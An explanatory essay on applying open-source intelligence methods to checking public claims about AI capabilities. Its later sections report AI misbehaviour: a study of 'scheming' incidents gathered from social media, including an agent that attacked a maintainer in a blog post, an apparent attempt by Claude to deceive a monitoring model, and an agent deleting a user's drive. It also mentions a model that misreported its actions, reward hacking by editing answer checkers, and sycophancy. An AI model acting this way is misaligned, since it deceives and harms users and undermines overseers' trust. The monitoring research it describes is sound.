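# What open-source intelligence practice teaches independent AI capability monitoring

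## What open-source investigators and outside AI monitors do

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) means findings that an investigator draws from publicly or commercially available material by a method others can check. Governments developed the practice by listening to foreign radio. Volunteers, human rights groups and newsrooms now use it to work out who fired a missile or who poisoned a dissident. A newer group of organisations and individuals does comparable work on artificial intelligence. These outside monitors test, estimate or report what AI systems can do, and they do not work for the companies that build them. They mainly study frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Governments, customers and researchers want a second opinion because the companies that publish figures about these systems also sell them.

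### Open-source intelligence and its history

ODNI and CIA's *The INT of First Resort* (2024), the US intelligence agencies' OSINT strategy for 2024 to 2026, defines OSINT narrowly, as intelligence that comes only from publicly or commercially available information and meets a specific need. A satellite photograph that costs thousands of dollars still counts as open because it is commercially available.

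Scholars also distinguish raw material from finished work. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025), in *The rise of open-source intelligence*, give the example of photographs of destroyed tanks from the war in Ukraine. Someone who reposts a photograph with a link to the Telegram channel it came from has passed on open-source information. It becomes intelligence when an analyst validates the source, works out what the photograph means in the wider war and presents the findings to people who need them. Without that work, an image can be misread, as when one social media account with more than 500,000 followers presented a satellite image of clouds and shadows over a desert as craters from Iranian missiles in Israel. A screenshot of an AI model's test score is likewise raw material until someone has checked where the number came from and how the tester got it.

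Open-source intelligence is much older than its name. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi trace it to Renaissance Venice, and date its more systematic form to the late nineteenth century, when armies set up general staffs and it became routine to read adversaries' newspapers. Permanent institutions came with radio. *The Scope of FBIS and BBC Open-Source Media Coverage, 1979–2008* (Leetaru, 2010) records that the BBC's monitoring service started a digest of foreign broadcasts on 22 August 1939. That November, a group at Princeton University began to transcribe and analyse shortwave propaganda with Rockefeller Foundation funding. The US government set up its own service in February 1941. The service absorbed the Princeton group, became known as the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), and by the end of 1942 was translating 500,000 words a day from 25 stations in 15 languages.

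FBIS analysts released their first analytic report on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Mercado quotes its central passage in *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*. The analysts wrote that Radio Tokyo had grown more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension in the Pacific, was making no appeals for peace. They worked from broadcasts that the Japanese government wanted foreigners to hear, and could tell that the appeals were missing because they had a record of the station's earlier behaviour. Their analysis had limits, since the passage names neither a target nor a date.

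After the war the British and American services divided the world between them and shared the results. By 1992 the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) followed more than 3,500 publications in 55 languages, and William Studeman, then deputy director of central intelligence, estimated that open sources could meet more than 80 per cent of many intelligence needs. FBIS became the Open Source Center after the 2004 intelligence reform law.

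Many people outside government took up this work around 2011, when phone videos of the Arab uprisings filled social media and newsrooms had no way to tell real footage from false. Malachy Browne, who was then at the Dublin company Storyful, recalls in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times's Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations* that the company developed verification practices to meet that need. Eliot Higgins started as a blogger who identified the munitions in images from Syria, according to the Reuters Institute's *Eliot Higgins*. In 2014 he founded Bellingcat, an investigative collective that became known for investigating the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine and that publishes guides to its methods. Browne joined the *New York Times* in 2016 and helped set up its visual investigations team. Other large newsrooms followed, including the *Washington Post*, the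 BBC and *Le Monde*. Lawyers and international bodies have since written standards for such material, including the Berkeley Protocol on digital evidence.

Bellingcat's best-known investigation, into Russian agents' poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020, shows how much outsiders can discover. According to CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, the Bellingcat researcher Christo Grozev compared leaked telephone records, flight records and Navalny's own memory of past journeys, and found which officers of the Russian security service had been following him. One of them had switched on a phone near Navalny's hotel on the night of the poisoning. The investigation is a borderline case of open-source intelligence, because leaked telephone records are hardly public in the ordinary sense. Some scholars would count only information that the investigator obtained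 legally, but Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi think that criterion is too narrow for a field that often works with such "grey" data.

People disagree about whether all this amounts to a revolution. Those who think it does point to how much material anyone can now reach. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi reply that this confuses the availability of data with the production of intelligence. Collecting, validating and interpreting material still takes subject knowledge, coordination and money, and the old problems of intelligence work (too much information, unreliable sources, legal and ethical limits) persist with the new data. They call the rise of OSINT an evolution and deny that it is democratising intelligence. Favere, who spent 15 years in the CIA's open-source units, disagrees on the last point in *Debating Open Source* (2024), crediting publicity for groups like Bellingcat with spreading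 the craft among citizen journalists. The two positions are partly compatible. Many more people now attempt the work, but the history supports Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi on what it takes to do it well. An FBIS analyst would have recognised both Grozev's method of comparing several imperfect records and the need for someone who knows the subject.

### Who monitors AI from outside

AI monitors also vary widely in skill and resources. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question and post the answer, while carefully measuring a frontier model may take a specialist team weeks. Four kinds of monitor do most of this work.

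Evaluators with company access can examine AI systems most closely. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. It is known for estimating "time horizons", the length of task that a model can complete. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have given it access to models and free use of them, but it takes no money from AI companies. A few evaluators now work inside a company as embedded assessors, under agreed terms.

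Public testers and leaderboards need no such arrangement. Arena runs a website where visitors compare answers from AI models and vote for the better one without knowing which model wrote which. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) summarised the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, a second Gemini model had 1,520, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 22nd with 1,488.

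These gaps are smaller than the ranks suggest. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads another by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. A 7-point lead therefore means about 51 wins in 100, and the 39-point gap between first and 22nd place means about 56. IT之家 also cautions that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and does not measure absolute ability. A voter may well prefer the clearer of two answers to a chemistry question without knowing which is correct.

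Trackers of chips and data centres study what the companies buy and build. Epoch AI, a research organisation that began in 2021, keeps a free database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems from 1950 to the present, with estimates of the computation, data, hardware and money behind them. It also tests models, so the categories overlap. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* explains that its Benchmarking Hub, a public page of test results, combines scores reported by developers, scores from third parties and scores from Epoch's own runs. Readers therefore need to notice where each score comes from.

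The rest are informal commentators and leakers, including employees who talk to journalists, programmers who search a company's apps for the names of unannounced products, and enthusiasts who compare notes online. In April 2024, a strong model named "gpt2-chatbot" appeared without explanation on Arena's site, then called Chatbot Arena. Users studied its answers and guessed that it came from OpenAI. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May, an employee confirmed that the company had been testing a version there under a similar name. The users were right about the maker, but many had also speculated that the model was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Informal sources are often the first to notice something, but they seldom document a method that others could check, so most of what they produce is closer to raw information than to OSINT.

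### What there is to monitor

Claims about "AI capabilities" run together three different objects, and the evidence for each is of a different quality.

Outsiders have the most evidence about what a released model can do, because they can buy access and run tests. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A benchmark score depends on the model and also on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, time and spending that the tester used to get the model's best performance. One part of elicitation is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it through many steps. For example, a model asked to repair a fault in a large program without a scaffold can only read the code it receives and write one reply. With a scaffold, it can search the files, run the program, read the error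 message and try again.

Elicitation can greatly change a model's measured performance. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in five. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and can reliably recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. A headline could truthfully report 20 per cent or 89 per cent for the same model. Arena gives a little of this context in its ranking by listing models with a setting, such as "High" or "Max", for how much effort the model puts into an answer.

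To assess what went into building a model, outside monitors mainly look at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Companies often keep this figure private, so monitors estimate it from technical papers, chip sales, satellite photographs of data centres and records of electricity supply. Much of this evidence exists because large buildings are hard to hide, and it can appear long before a model does. Epoch AI values data-centre construction as an early and concrete signal of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing. However, two companies with equal computing power can produce models of quite different ability if one has better training methods, and satellite photographs don't show how a data centre's owner divides the chips between training new models and serving customers.

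**What unreleased models can do.** Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and may never sell some of them. The public evidence about these models consists of companies' claims about their own models, reports from evaluators the companies have given access, leaks, and extrapolation from released models. Ordinary public testing doesn't cover unreleased models. For instance, the dashboard described in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* covers publicly available models. Outsiders can be somewhat confident that a company probably has a model better than its best product, but much less confident about how much better it is.

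### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Other people control much of the evidence that war investigators and AI monitors rely on. Sometimes the subject of the investigation controls it. A Russian military site near St Petersburg disappeared from Yandex Maps under squares of copied trees, and *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes how other providers' images revealed the buildings underneath. In other cases the supplier controls it. *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026) reports that free images of those areas from two European satellite systems appeared to be arriving 24 hours late, which slows down everyone who relies on them. An AI company is both subject and supplier. It decides which models outsiders may use, at what settings and price, and which of its own results to publish.

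Investigators deal with doctored sources by finding a second, independent source. For example, they can compare images of the same place from several firms. AI monitors can only partly do the same. When a model is closed, meaning it runs only on its maker's computers, every outside tester relies on that company to serve the model it names. Outsiders can keep and run their own copy of a model only if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are available for anyone to download.

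Investigators and monitors also differ in their relations with the organizations they study. METR's work depends in part on access that AI companies grant, whereas Grozev investigated the Russian security service without its help. Cooperation lets monitors see evidence that outsiders otherwise couldn't, but companies can withdraw that access.

A deeper difference is the kind of fact each group tries to establish. Browne says that after an event such as the bombing of a school in Iran, investigators ask first whether it happened, then exactly what happened, and then who did it. A strike leaves traces, such as a crater, a video or a fragment of metal, but investigators cannot repeat it to collect better evidence. Several expert teams analysed footage of the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza on 17 October 2023. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we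 can’t trust our eyes* recounts that some of them contradicted one another, and that corrections and editors' notes followed.

A capability is what philosophers would call a disposition, rather than an event. Sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. Similarly, a model that can find security flaws in software would do so under suitable conditions, but there may be no trace of the ability until someone creates them. Test scores are therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot. A success shows that the model has the ability, provided it had not seen the answers in training and did not cheat, whereas a failure shows only that the tester did not bring the ability out with the scaffold and budget used.

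AI monitors do have an advantage over war investigators. While a released model remains available, a sceptic can rerun a test with the same settings, or better ones, as often as money allows. Two teams that disagree about a model's score can run an experiment, whereas the disagreement about Al-Ahli led to more argument over the same few videos. Monitors lose this advantage with an unreleased model, because they are still looking for a disposition that may have left no public trace, and they can't test for it unless the company agrees.

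## Tracing a capability claim to its source and grading it

A monitor checking a claim about an AI system first has to know exactly what someone claimed, about which model, and on what evidence. Many claims reach readers as a screenshot of a chart or a chat, several reposts away from the person who ran the test. Open-source investigators have the same problem with videos of explosions and have written rules for dealing with it.

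### The Berkeley Protocol's investigation cycle

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) has the most detailed rules. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school held more than 150 consultations with experts and wrote the protocol so that courts and fact-finding missions could rely on material from the internet. The protocol divides an investigation into a cycle of six phases, which investigators may repeat many times because each discovery raises new questions.

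The work starts with online inquiry, which covers one-off searches and regular monitoring of chosen accounts. Investigators write down their question, starting facts, assumptions and the search terms that led to useful material. They may also list in advance what would count against their theory. Someone investigating whether a model can find security flaws would therefore search for reports of failure as well as success.

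The investigator then makes a preliminary assessment of whether the item is relevant, looks reliable, is safe to download and is likely to disappear. If it may disappear, the investigator saves the best available version and looks for an earlier one afterwards.

Evidence collected for use in court should include, at a minimum, the web address, the page's underlying code and a capture of the full page with the date and time. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley also recommend a hash value, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, so anyone can later confirm that a copy matches the file the investigator saved, though not that the file was genuine when it was saved.

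Preservation means keeping that original untouched, analysing a copy, and logging everyone who handles either. Lawyers call this log a chain of custody. The advice is to keep at least three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place.

Verification covers the source, the file and the content. Investigators try to find where an item first appeared, but they can only identify the "first copy found online", since people may have shared it privately before then. They also check how the source makes money, how specific the claim is (a precise claim is easier to disprove), and whether the content is consistent with itself and with outside information. In the last phase, analysis, they interpret what they have and identify the gaps.

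In PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, the investigative reporter Gisela Pérez de Acha argues that the protocol suits people who build cases for international courts, but that a formal chain of custody is an unreasonable demand on a reporter with a deadline. She says pretending otherwise produces "compliance theater". She still wants reporters to archive their material and to treat what they find online as a lead that needs corroboration. AI monitors fall between these two groups. They rarely have to satisfy a judge, but someone may well dispute a score a year later, when the model is no longer available and only the monitor's files remain.

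In *Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network reposted, three Bellingcat researchers describe what goes wrong when people skip these steps. The errors are leaving out the original source, cheering for a side, failing to archive, lacking context, misusing tools, editing footage and racing to be first.

Most of these errors have an obvious counterpart in AI. Accounts that repost war videos often add a watermark, which makes the original harder to find with an image search. Similarly, a benchmark chart is harder to trace once its footnotes have been cropped out. The error about context is easier to miss. In December 2023, online sleuths saw a private jet leave Anaheim for Toronto and concluded that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was about to join the Toronto Blue Jays, but the passenger was a Canadian businessman. People who find an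 unfamiliar model name in a company's app make the same kind of inference, often without knowing how many names the company tries out and drops.

### What to write down about an AI claim

A record for an AI claim needs different entries from a record for a video, because an AI result depends so much on how the tester ran the model.

| Entry | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Original post: address, author and earliest copy found | Reposts drop qualifications |
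| Model version: exact identifier and effort setting | One product name can cover several models |
| Date and time of the test | The company may have changed the model since |
| Prompt: full text, with any standing instructions and attached files | Wording can change the answer |
| Scaffold: tools, software version and limit on steps | A model with tools can do things that it cannot do alone |
| Number of attempts, including failures | The best of ten tries is a different result from one try |
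| Cost in money and computing time | A success may be too expensive for others to repeat |
| Grader: a person, a program or another model, with the marking rules | A lenient grader raises the score |
| Archived copy: saved page, raw output and hash | Authors edit and delete posts |

Few posts contain all of this. A monitor should write "unknown" in the empty rows rather than assume the usual values, because the gaps limit what can be concluded from the claim. A post that gives a model's name and one impressive answer, but not the number of attempts, shows that the model could produce the answer but not how often it would.

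The prompt deserves particular care because its wording can change the answer. Staff of the human rights group WITNESS give an example in Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. They showed Google's Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv and asked a neutral question, and the model identified the scene correctly. When they said they had read that the photograph was from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, the model placed it in Los Angeles and invented supporting details. A screenshot of the second answer without the question would look like a failure of image recognition.

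The WITNESS staff also found that later tests of the same kind gave better answers, and they list hidden updates among the reasons outsiders cannot reliably reproduce a model's output. Preservation is therefore more urgent for AI than for most online evidence. Somebody usually still has a copy of a deleted video, but when a company replaces or withdraws a model it hosts on its own computers, outsiders have no copy and can preserve only what the model produced.

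A model can change within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company began to withdraw it three days later. A tester who noted "GPT-4o, April 2025" can't now tell which version gave the answers. Many companies let programmers choose a dated version instead of a general name that always points to the latest one, which helps until the company retires the dated version. Open-weight models are much easier to identify, because a tester can keep the weights and publish a hash that lets anyone confirm they are running the same model.

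Saved output is useful even after the model is gone. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, which many people took as proof that the model had got much worse. The researchers had published the raw answers, and when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined them, they found that the March version had nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". The March version scored well because every number in the test was prime. After Chen's team added numbers that were not prime, accuracy was 84 per cent for March and 51 per cent for June. The model's behaviour had certainly changed, but the first test was a very poor measure of mathematical ability, and nobody could have discovered that from the scores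 alone.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Once the monitor has a record, they need to decide how much to believe it. British naval intelligence developed a scheme for this, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An evaluator gives each report a letter for the source's track record and a number for the credibility of the information itself.

The letters grade the source from A (completely reliable) through B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable) and D (not usually reliable) to E (unreliable). F means that the evaluator has no basis for judging the source, for instance because it is new. The numbers grade the information from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) through 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true) and 4 (doubtful) to 5 (improbable), and 6 means that the evaluator cannot judge whether it is true. Neither F nor 6 is a low grade,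 and a new source may turn out to be excellent. The source and the information are graded separately because a good source can pass on something false and a bad one can be right.

Claims in a single company announcement can need different grades. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the company's claims that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models and meaningfully approximated "artificial general intelligence". OpenAI is at least a B source on whether it is releasing a model, and the information becomes a 1 as soon as outside customers use it. C3 is a fair grade for the claim that the model beats a competitor's until someone else repeats the tests, because OpenAI has an interest in the result and chooses which tests to publish. The claim about general intelligence gets a 6 because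 people define the term so differently that no agreed test could confirm or refute it.

Strictly, the code gives each source one letter. For AI companies, a separate letter for each subject makes more sense, because the same company can be reliable about dates and prices but much less reliable about its competitors.

The difficulty with a press leak is working out who the source is. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post about an unannounced Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, in a data store the company had left open to the public. According to Quartz, Fortune asked two cybersecurity researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, to assess the documents separately. Pauwels counted nearly 3,000 files that had not appeared on Anthropic's public pages. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store, and confirmed that it was testing a model it called "the most capable we've built to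 date".

The model's existence rated B2 when the documents turned up and B1 after Anthropic confirmed it, which is about as good as a leak gets. The draft's statement that the model had "dramatically higher" test scores than its predecessors needs a separate grade. *Fortune* had established that Anthropic wrote those words, but the two researchers could examine only the files, not the model, so the source for the scores was still Anthropic. The leaked text was a draft press release that Anthropic was thinking of publishing, so it shouldn't be treated as more candid than a press release, as leaks often are. C3 is about right for the scores too.

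An anonymous account normally starts at F. In August 2024, an account that decorated its posts with strawberries gained a large following by promising that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model on a particular Tuesday. A reply to one of its posts from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't corroborate anything, though many readers took it as a hint that the account had inside knowledge. OpenAI published a revised coding benchmark that Tuesday and released the model, o1, a month later. An evaluator should have started with F3, since OpenAI plausibly had such a model, and moved the letter towards D after the Tuesday passed without a release.

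People struggle to use the code as its designers intended. Evaluators mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that their opinion of the source decides their opinion of the information. In an experiment published in 1975, US Army captains compared pairs of coded reports and also gave a probability for each code. In about a third of cases, the comparisons and probabilities conflicted or left the order unclear. A monitor who publishes a grade should therefore write the reason beside it, as in "C3, because only the company has run the test".

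### How leaks about coming models turned out

Checking how past leaks turned out helps in judging new ones. Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a chart circulated on social media comparing GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) with a rumoured 100 trillion for GPT-4. The 100 trillion figure dates from 2021, when the head of the chip company Cerebras told *Wired* what he had gathered from talking to OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed it in January 2023. OpenAI has never published the true number, but the best-known unofficial estimate is about 1.8 trillion, less than a fiftieth of the rumour.

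In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. It linked the warning to a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. The project was real, and Reuters later reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry. It led to o1, released in September 2024, which was a considerable advance in mathematics and coding, but no catastrophe followed its release.

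Leaked release dates have been less reliable than leaked model names. In October 2024 *The Verge* reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model called Orion by December. Altman called the report "fake news". Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, so the report had the wrong month but was right about the model, and Altman's denial was a poor guide to both.

A leak can describe a company's plans accurately even if the planned release never happens. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had got worse: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. Anyone who had leaked the October date in early September would have described the plan correctly but looked like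 a fraud a month later. A release forecast should therefore state the plan and the date as separate claims.

The Mythos leak was right about the model, and Anthropic has kept the name for later versions. The name was uncertain at first, though, because there were two drafts of the post, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

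In these cases, the leaks were most accurate about whether a model or project existed, which a single document or insider can establish. They were less accurate about dates, which depend on future decisions, and about size and importance, where many people can repeat a number or phrase without checking it. These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people remember the leaks that came true and the spectacular failures, but hardly anyone keeps a list of the rumours that faded.

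### Circular reporting

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley list circular reporting among the problems that can make online information look more reliable than it is. In circular reporting, several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from the same source. The Mythos story is a harmless example. *Quartz* and *The Decoder* were relaying *Fortune*'s find, so a reader could easily count three sources when there was one leak, plus Anthropic's confirmation.

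Some arithmetic shows how much damage the mistake can do. Suppose that a rumour says a company will release a new model this month, and that past experience makes the chance 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a leak appears. Leaks like this one are twice as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the rumour is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

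The odds become 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, a probability of 1 in 3, so the rumour is still more likely false than true.

Two other accounts now repeat the leak. A reader who treats all three reports as independent multiplies the odds by 2 three times and gets 1/4 × 8 = 2, or 67 per cent. The rumour has gone from unlikely to likely, although the repeats added no new information. With ten reports, including the original leak, the same reader would reach 99.6 per cent.

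A mere copy should get a factor of 1, because accounts that repost leaks would have reposted this one whether or not it was true. If one of the two later accounts had its own informant, with the same factor of 2, the odds would be 1/4 × 2 × 2 = 1, or 50 per cent. The monitor therefore needs to find out which reports would have existed without the first. Identical figures, a shared spelling mistake and an "according to" halfway down the page suggest a copy, as does the order in which the posts appeared. If the monitor can't tell, they should calculate both ways and publish the range, here 33 to 50 per cent.

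### Boston in 2013 and the Erdős problems in 2025

Three days after the bombing of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, the FBI published photographs of two suspects. Reddit users had already set up a forum to search pictures of the crowd. Some thought one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing since March. In the early hours of 19 April, as police pursued the suspects, people on Twitter wrote that the police radio had named Tripathi. Journalists with large followings repeated the claim, and many Reddit users congratulated themselves on beating the professionals.

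Within hours the authorities identified the suspects as Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. The journalist Alexis Madrigal later went through recordings of the police radio for *The Atlantic* and found no mention of Tripathi's name. Tripathi had nothing to do with the attack, but strangers had meanwhile bombarded his family with messages. Reddit's general manager apologised to the family, and on 23 April police recovered Tripathi's body from a river in Providence.

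The resemblance, the disappearance and the police broadcast were weaker evidence than they seemed. There was no such broadcast, at least as people described it, and the resemblance was worth very little. If one young man in a thousand could pass for a figure in a blurred photograph, greater Boston alone would have had hundreds of candidates. Bellingcat's researchers say in GIJN's version of their list that a similar face or the same name is never enough to identify someone as an attacker. Amateurs made the same mistake after a shooting in Allen, Texas, in 2023 and a stabbing at Bondi Junction in Sydney.

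In the AI case, people got the claim wrong even though the original source was easy to find. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that records which are solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney put thousands of queries to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found solutions to ten problems that Sellke's post described as "listed as open" on the site. A colleague had already explained that a similar result came from literature search, in which the model had found a proof about 20 years old.

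Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his website meant only that he personally did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but it is a different ability from proving something new.

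Two entries in the record would have exposed the error. The original post had a qualification that the later one left out, and the "grader", the authority for calling the problems unsolved, was a label on a website that one person maintained. Because of the deletion, anyone who started looking into the claim a day later had to rely on other people's screenshots, which is why investigators archive first.

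A year later, AI systems were producing new proofs of major results, and their makers offered much better evidence. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer program had checked that each step follows from the ones before it, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. That month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. An OpenAI model had supplied the main ideas, which the three verified and simplified.

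A computer check would not have prevented the 2025 mistake, however. The ten Erdős solutions were presumably correct, so a proof-checking program would have passed them. Such a program can't determine who proved a result first. People who know the literature have to do that. The question of credit came up again with Yang–Mills, when Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which the proof rests. A monitor should grade "the proof is correct" and "the AI did it first" as separate claims.

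### Collecting AI incidents from public posts

So far the monitor has had one claim to trace. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to do the same for millions of posts. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes acting against a user's wishes without hiding it. Most earlier evidence came from laboratory experiments, where critics could say researchers had set the model up to misbehave.

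The team searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that an ordinary error was a less plausible explanation. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher.

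The next step dealt with circular reporting. Software grouped posts that described events in similar language, then merged groups if their texts were similar enough and they involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers reviewed 14 viral incidents by hand. The process left 698 incidents, so more than a fifth of the high-scoring posts were repeats.

Nearly three quarters of the incidents, 516, scored 5. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The evidence for this incident is much better than for most, because Shambaugh published his own account and the agent's owner released its instructions.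 Those instructions had not been explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour.

The team's monthly incident count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, which is the result that attracts attention. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold.

The reliability of the total depends on the scoring. Two experts scored 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the average of their scores at 0.77, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe as better than the agreement between the humans. That comparison slightly favors the model, because the average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's, and because the team used the same 52 posts to pick the best of nine models.

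The bigger problem is that genuine incidents are rare among the posts. If the model wrongly passed just 1 in 400 of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 460 false incidents, half of the 895. Fifty-two hand-picked posts can't rule out an error rate that low, so the total of 698 could be far from the true number. The growth is better supported, because with a constant error rate, false incidents would have risen about 1.7-fold, in line with the posts, not 4.9-fold.

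Real growth in reports could have several explanations, which the researchers set out fairly. Models may have become more inclined to scheme. But companies also released several new agents in those five months, more people were using them for longer tasks, and users may have got better at documenting what went wrong. To tell these explanations apart, the team would need to know in how many interactions a model could have misbehaved but didn't, and only the companies have anything like that figure. The team also searched only X, where programmers and AI enthusiasts are overrepresented, and many people who see an agent misbehave at work can't post about it.

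Authenticity is a further weakness. The team could not verify one of its most striking finds, a screenshot that seems to show Claude trying to deceive a second model that summarises its reasoning. They prefer links to shared chats, which they say nobody can doctor. Links are better than screenshots, but a user can set standing instructions beforehand that readers of the shared chat may never see. The scores are also based on a post's content and not on its author's record, so every source would get an F under the Admiralty Code, meaning its reliability cannot be judged.

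Even an authentic transcript can leave it unclear why an agent acted as it did. In one incident, a user told Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a cache, and it deleted the user's entire drive, including years of photographs. That may be misalignment, or the tool may have got the folder wrong. The researchers concede that the most severe harms they found are hard to attribute to scheming. Their collection is good evidence that, outside the laboratory, agents sometimes ignore instructions and give users false accounts of their work, and it supplies cases for others to test. The next step in checking any single incident is to contact the person who posted it and ask for the full log, just as an investigator would contact the person who posted a video.

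## Repeating the tests that companies announce

Tracing a score back to a company's blog post shows who claimed it and sometimes how they ran the test, but not whether anyone else would get the same score. To learn that, a monitor needs an independent rerun, in which someone other than the company repeats the test. The two scores are often close. When they aren't, it can take some work to find out whether the company exaggerated, the tester made a mistake, or they measured different things.

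### How a rerun works

The tester starts by confirming that the model on sale is the one the company tested. For a closed model, the tester matches the version identifier and effort setting to the announcement and, if the announcement is vague, asks the company. For an open-weight model, many testers pay a hosting company to run the weights. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group looks for a host that runs an open model correctly and keeps no copy of the data, because many of METR's tasks are private.

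The tester then decides on the elicitation. Copying the company's prompts, tools and budget as closely as possible tests whether it reported honestly, while changing them tests how well the result holds up. Published methods make copying easier. Epoch AI releases the task code for several of its tests, and *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, includes the prompts and the rules for extracting answers.

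METR chooses its own setup. Its staff try out scaffolds on a small "dev set" of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability before moving to a separate, larger "test set". If they adjusted the scaffold while watching the final score, they would end up with one that suited the test tasks in particular.

Next, METR launches six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but staff often have to restart runs because the software breaks or a task needs repair.

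Afterwards someone has to read the transcripts. Models sometimes earn points without solving the task, for instance by editing the program that checks the answer, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and human readers, and several people review the flagged runs before deciding the score. They also check whether the model ran out of tokens, the chunks of text used to measure its budget. Transcripts also help testers check the answer key, because if several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, the mistake may well be in the key.

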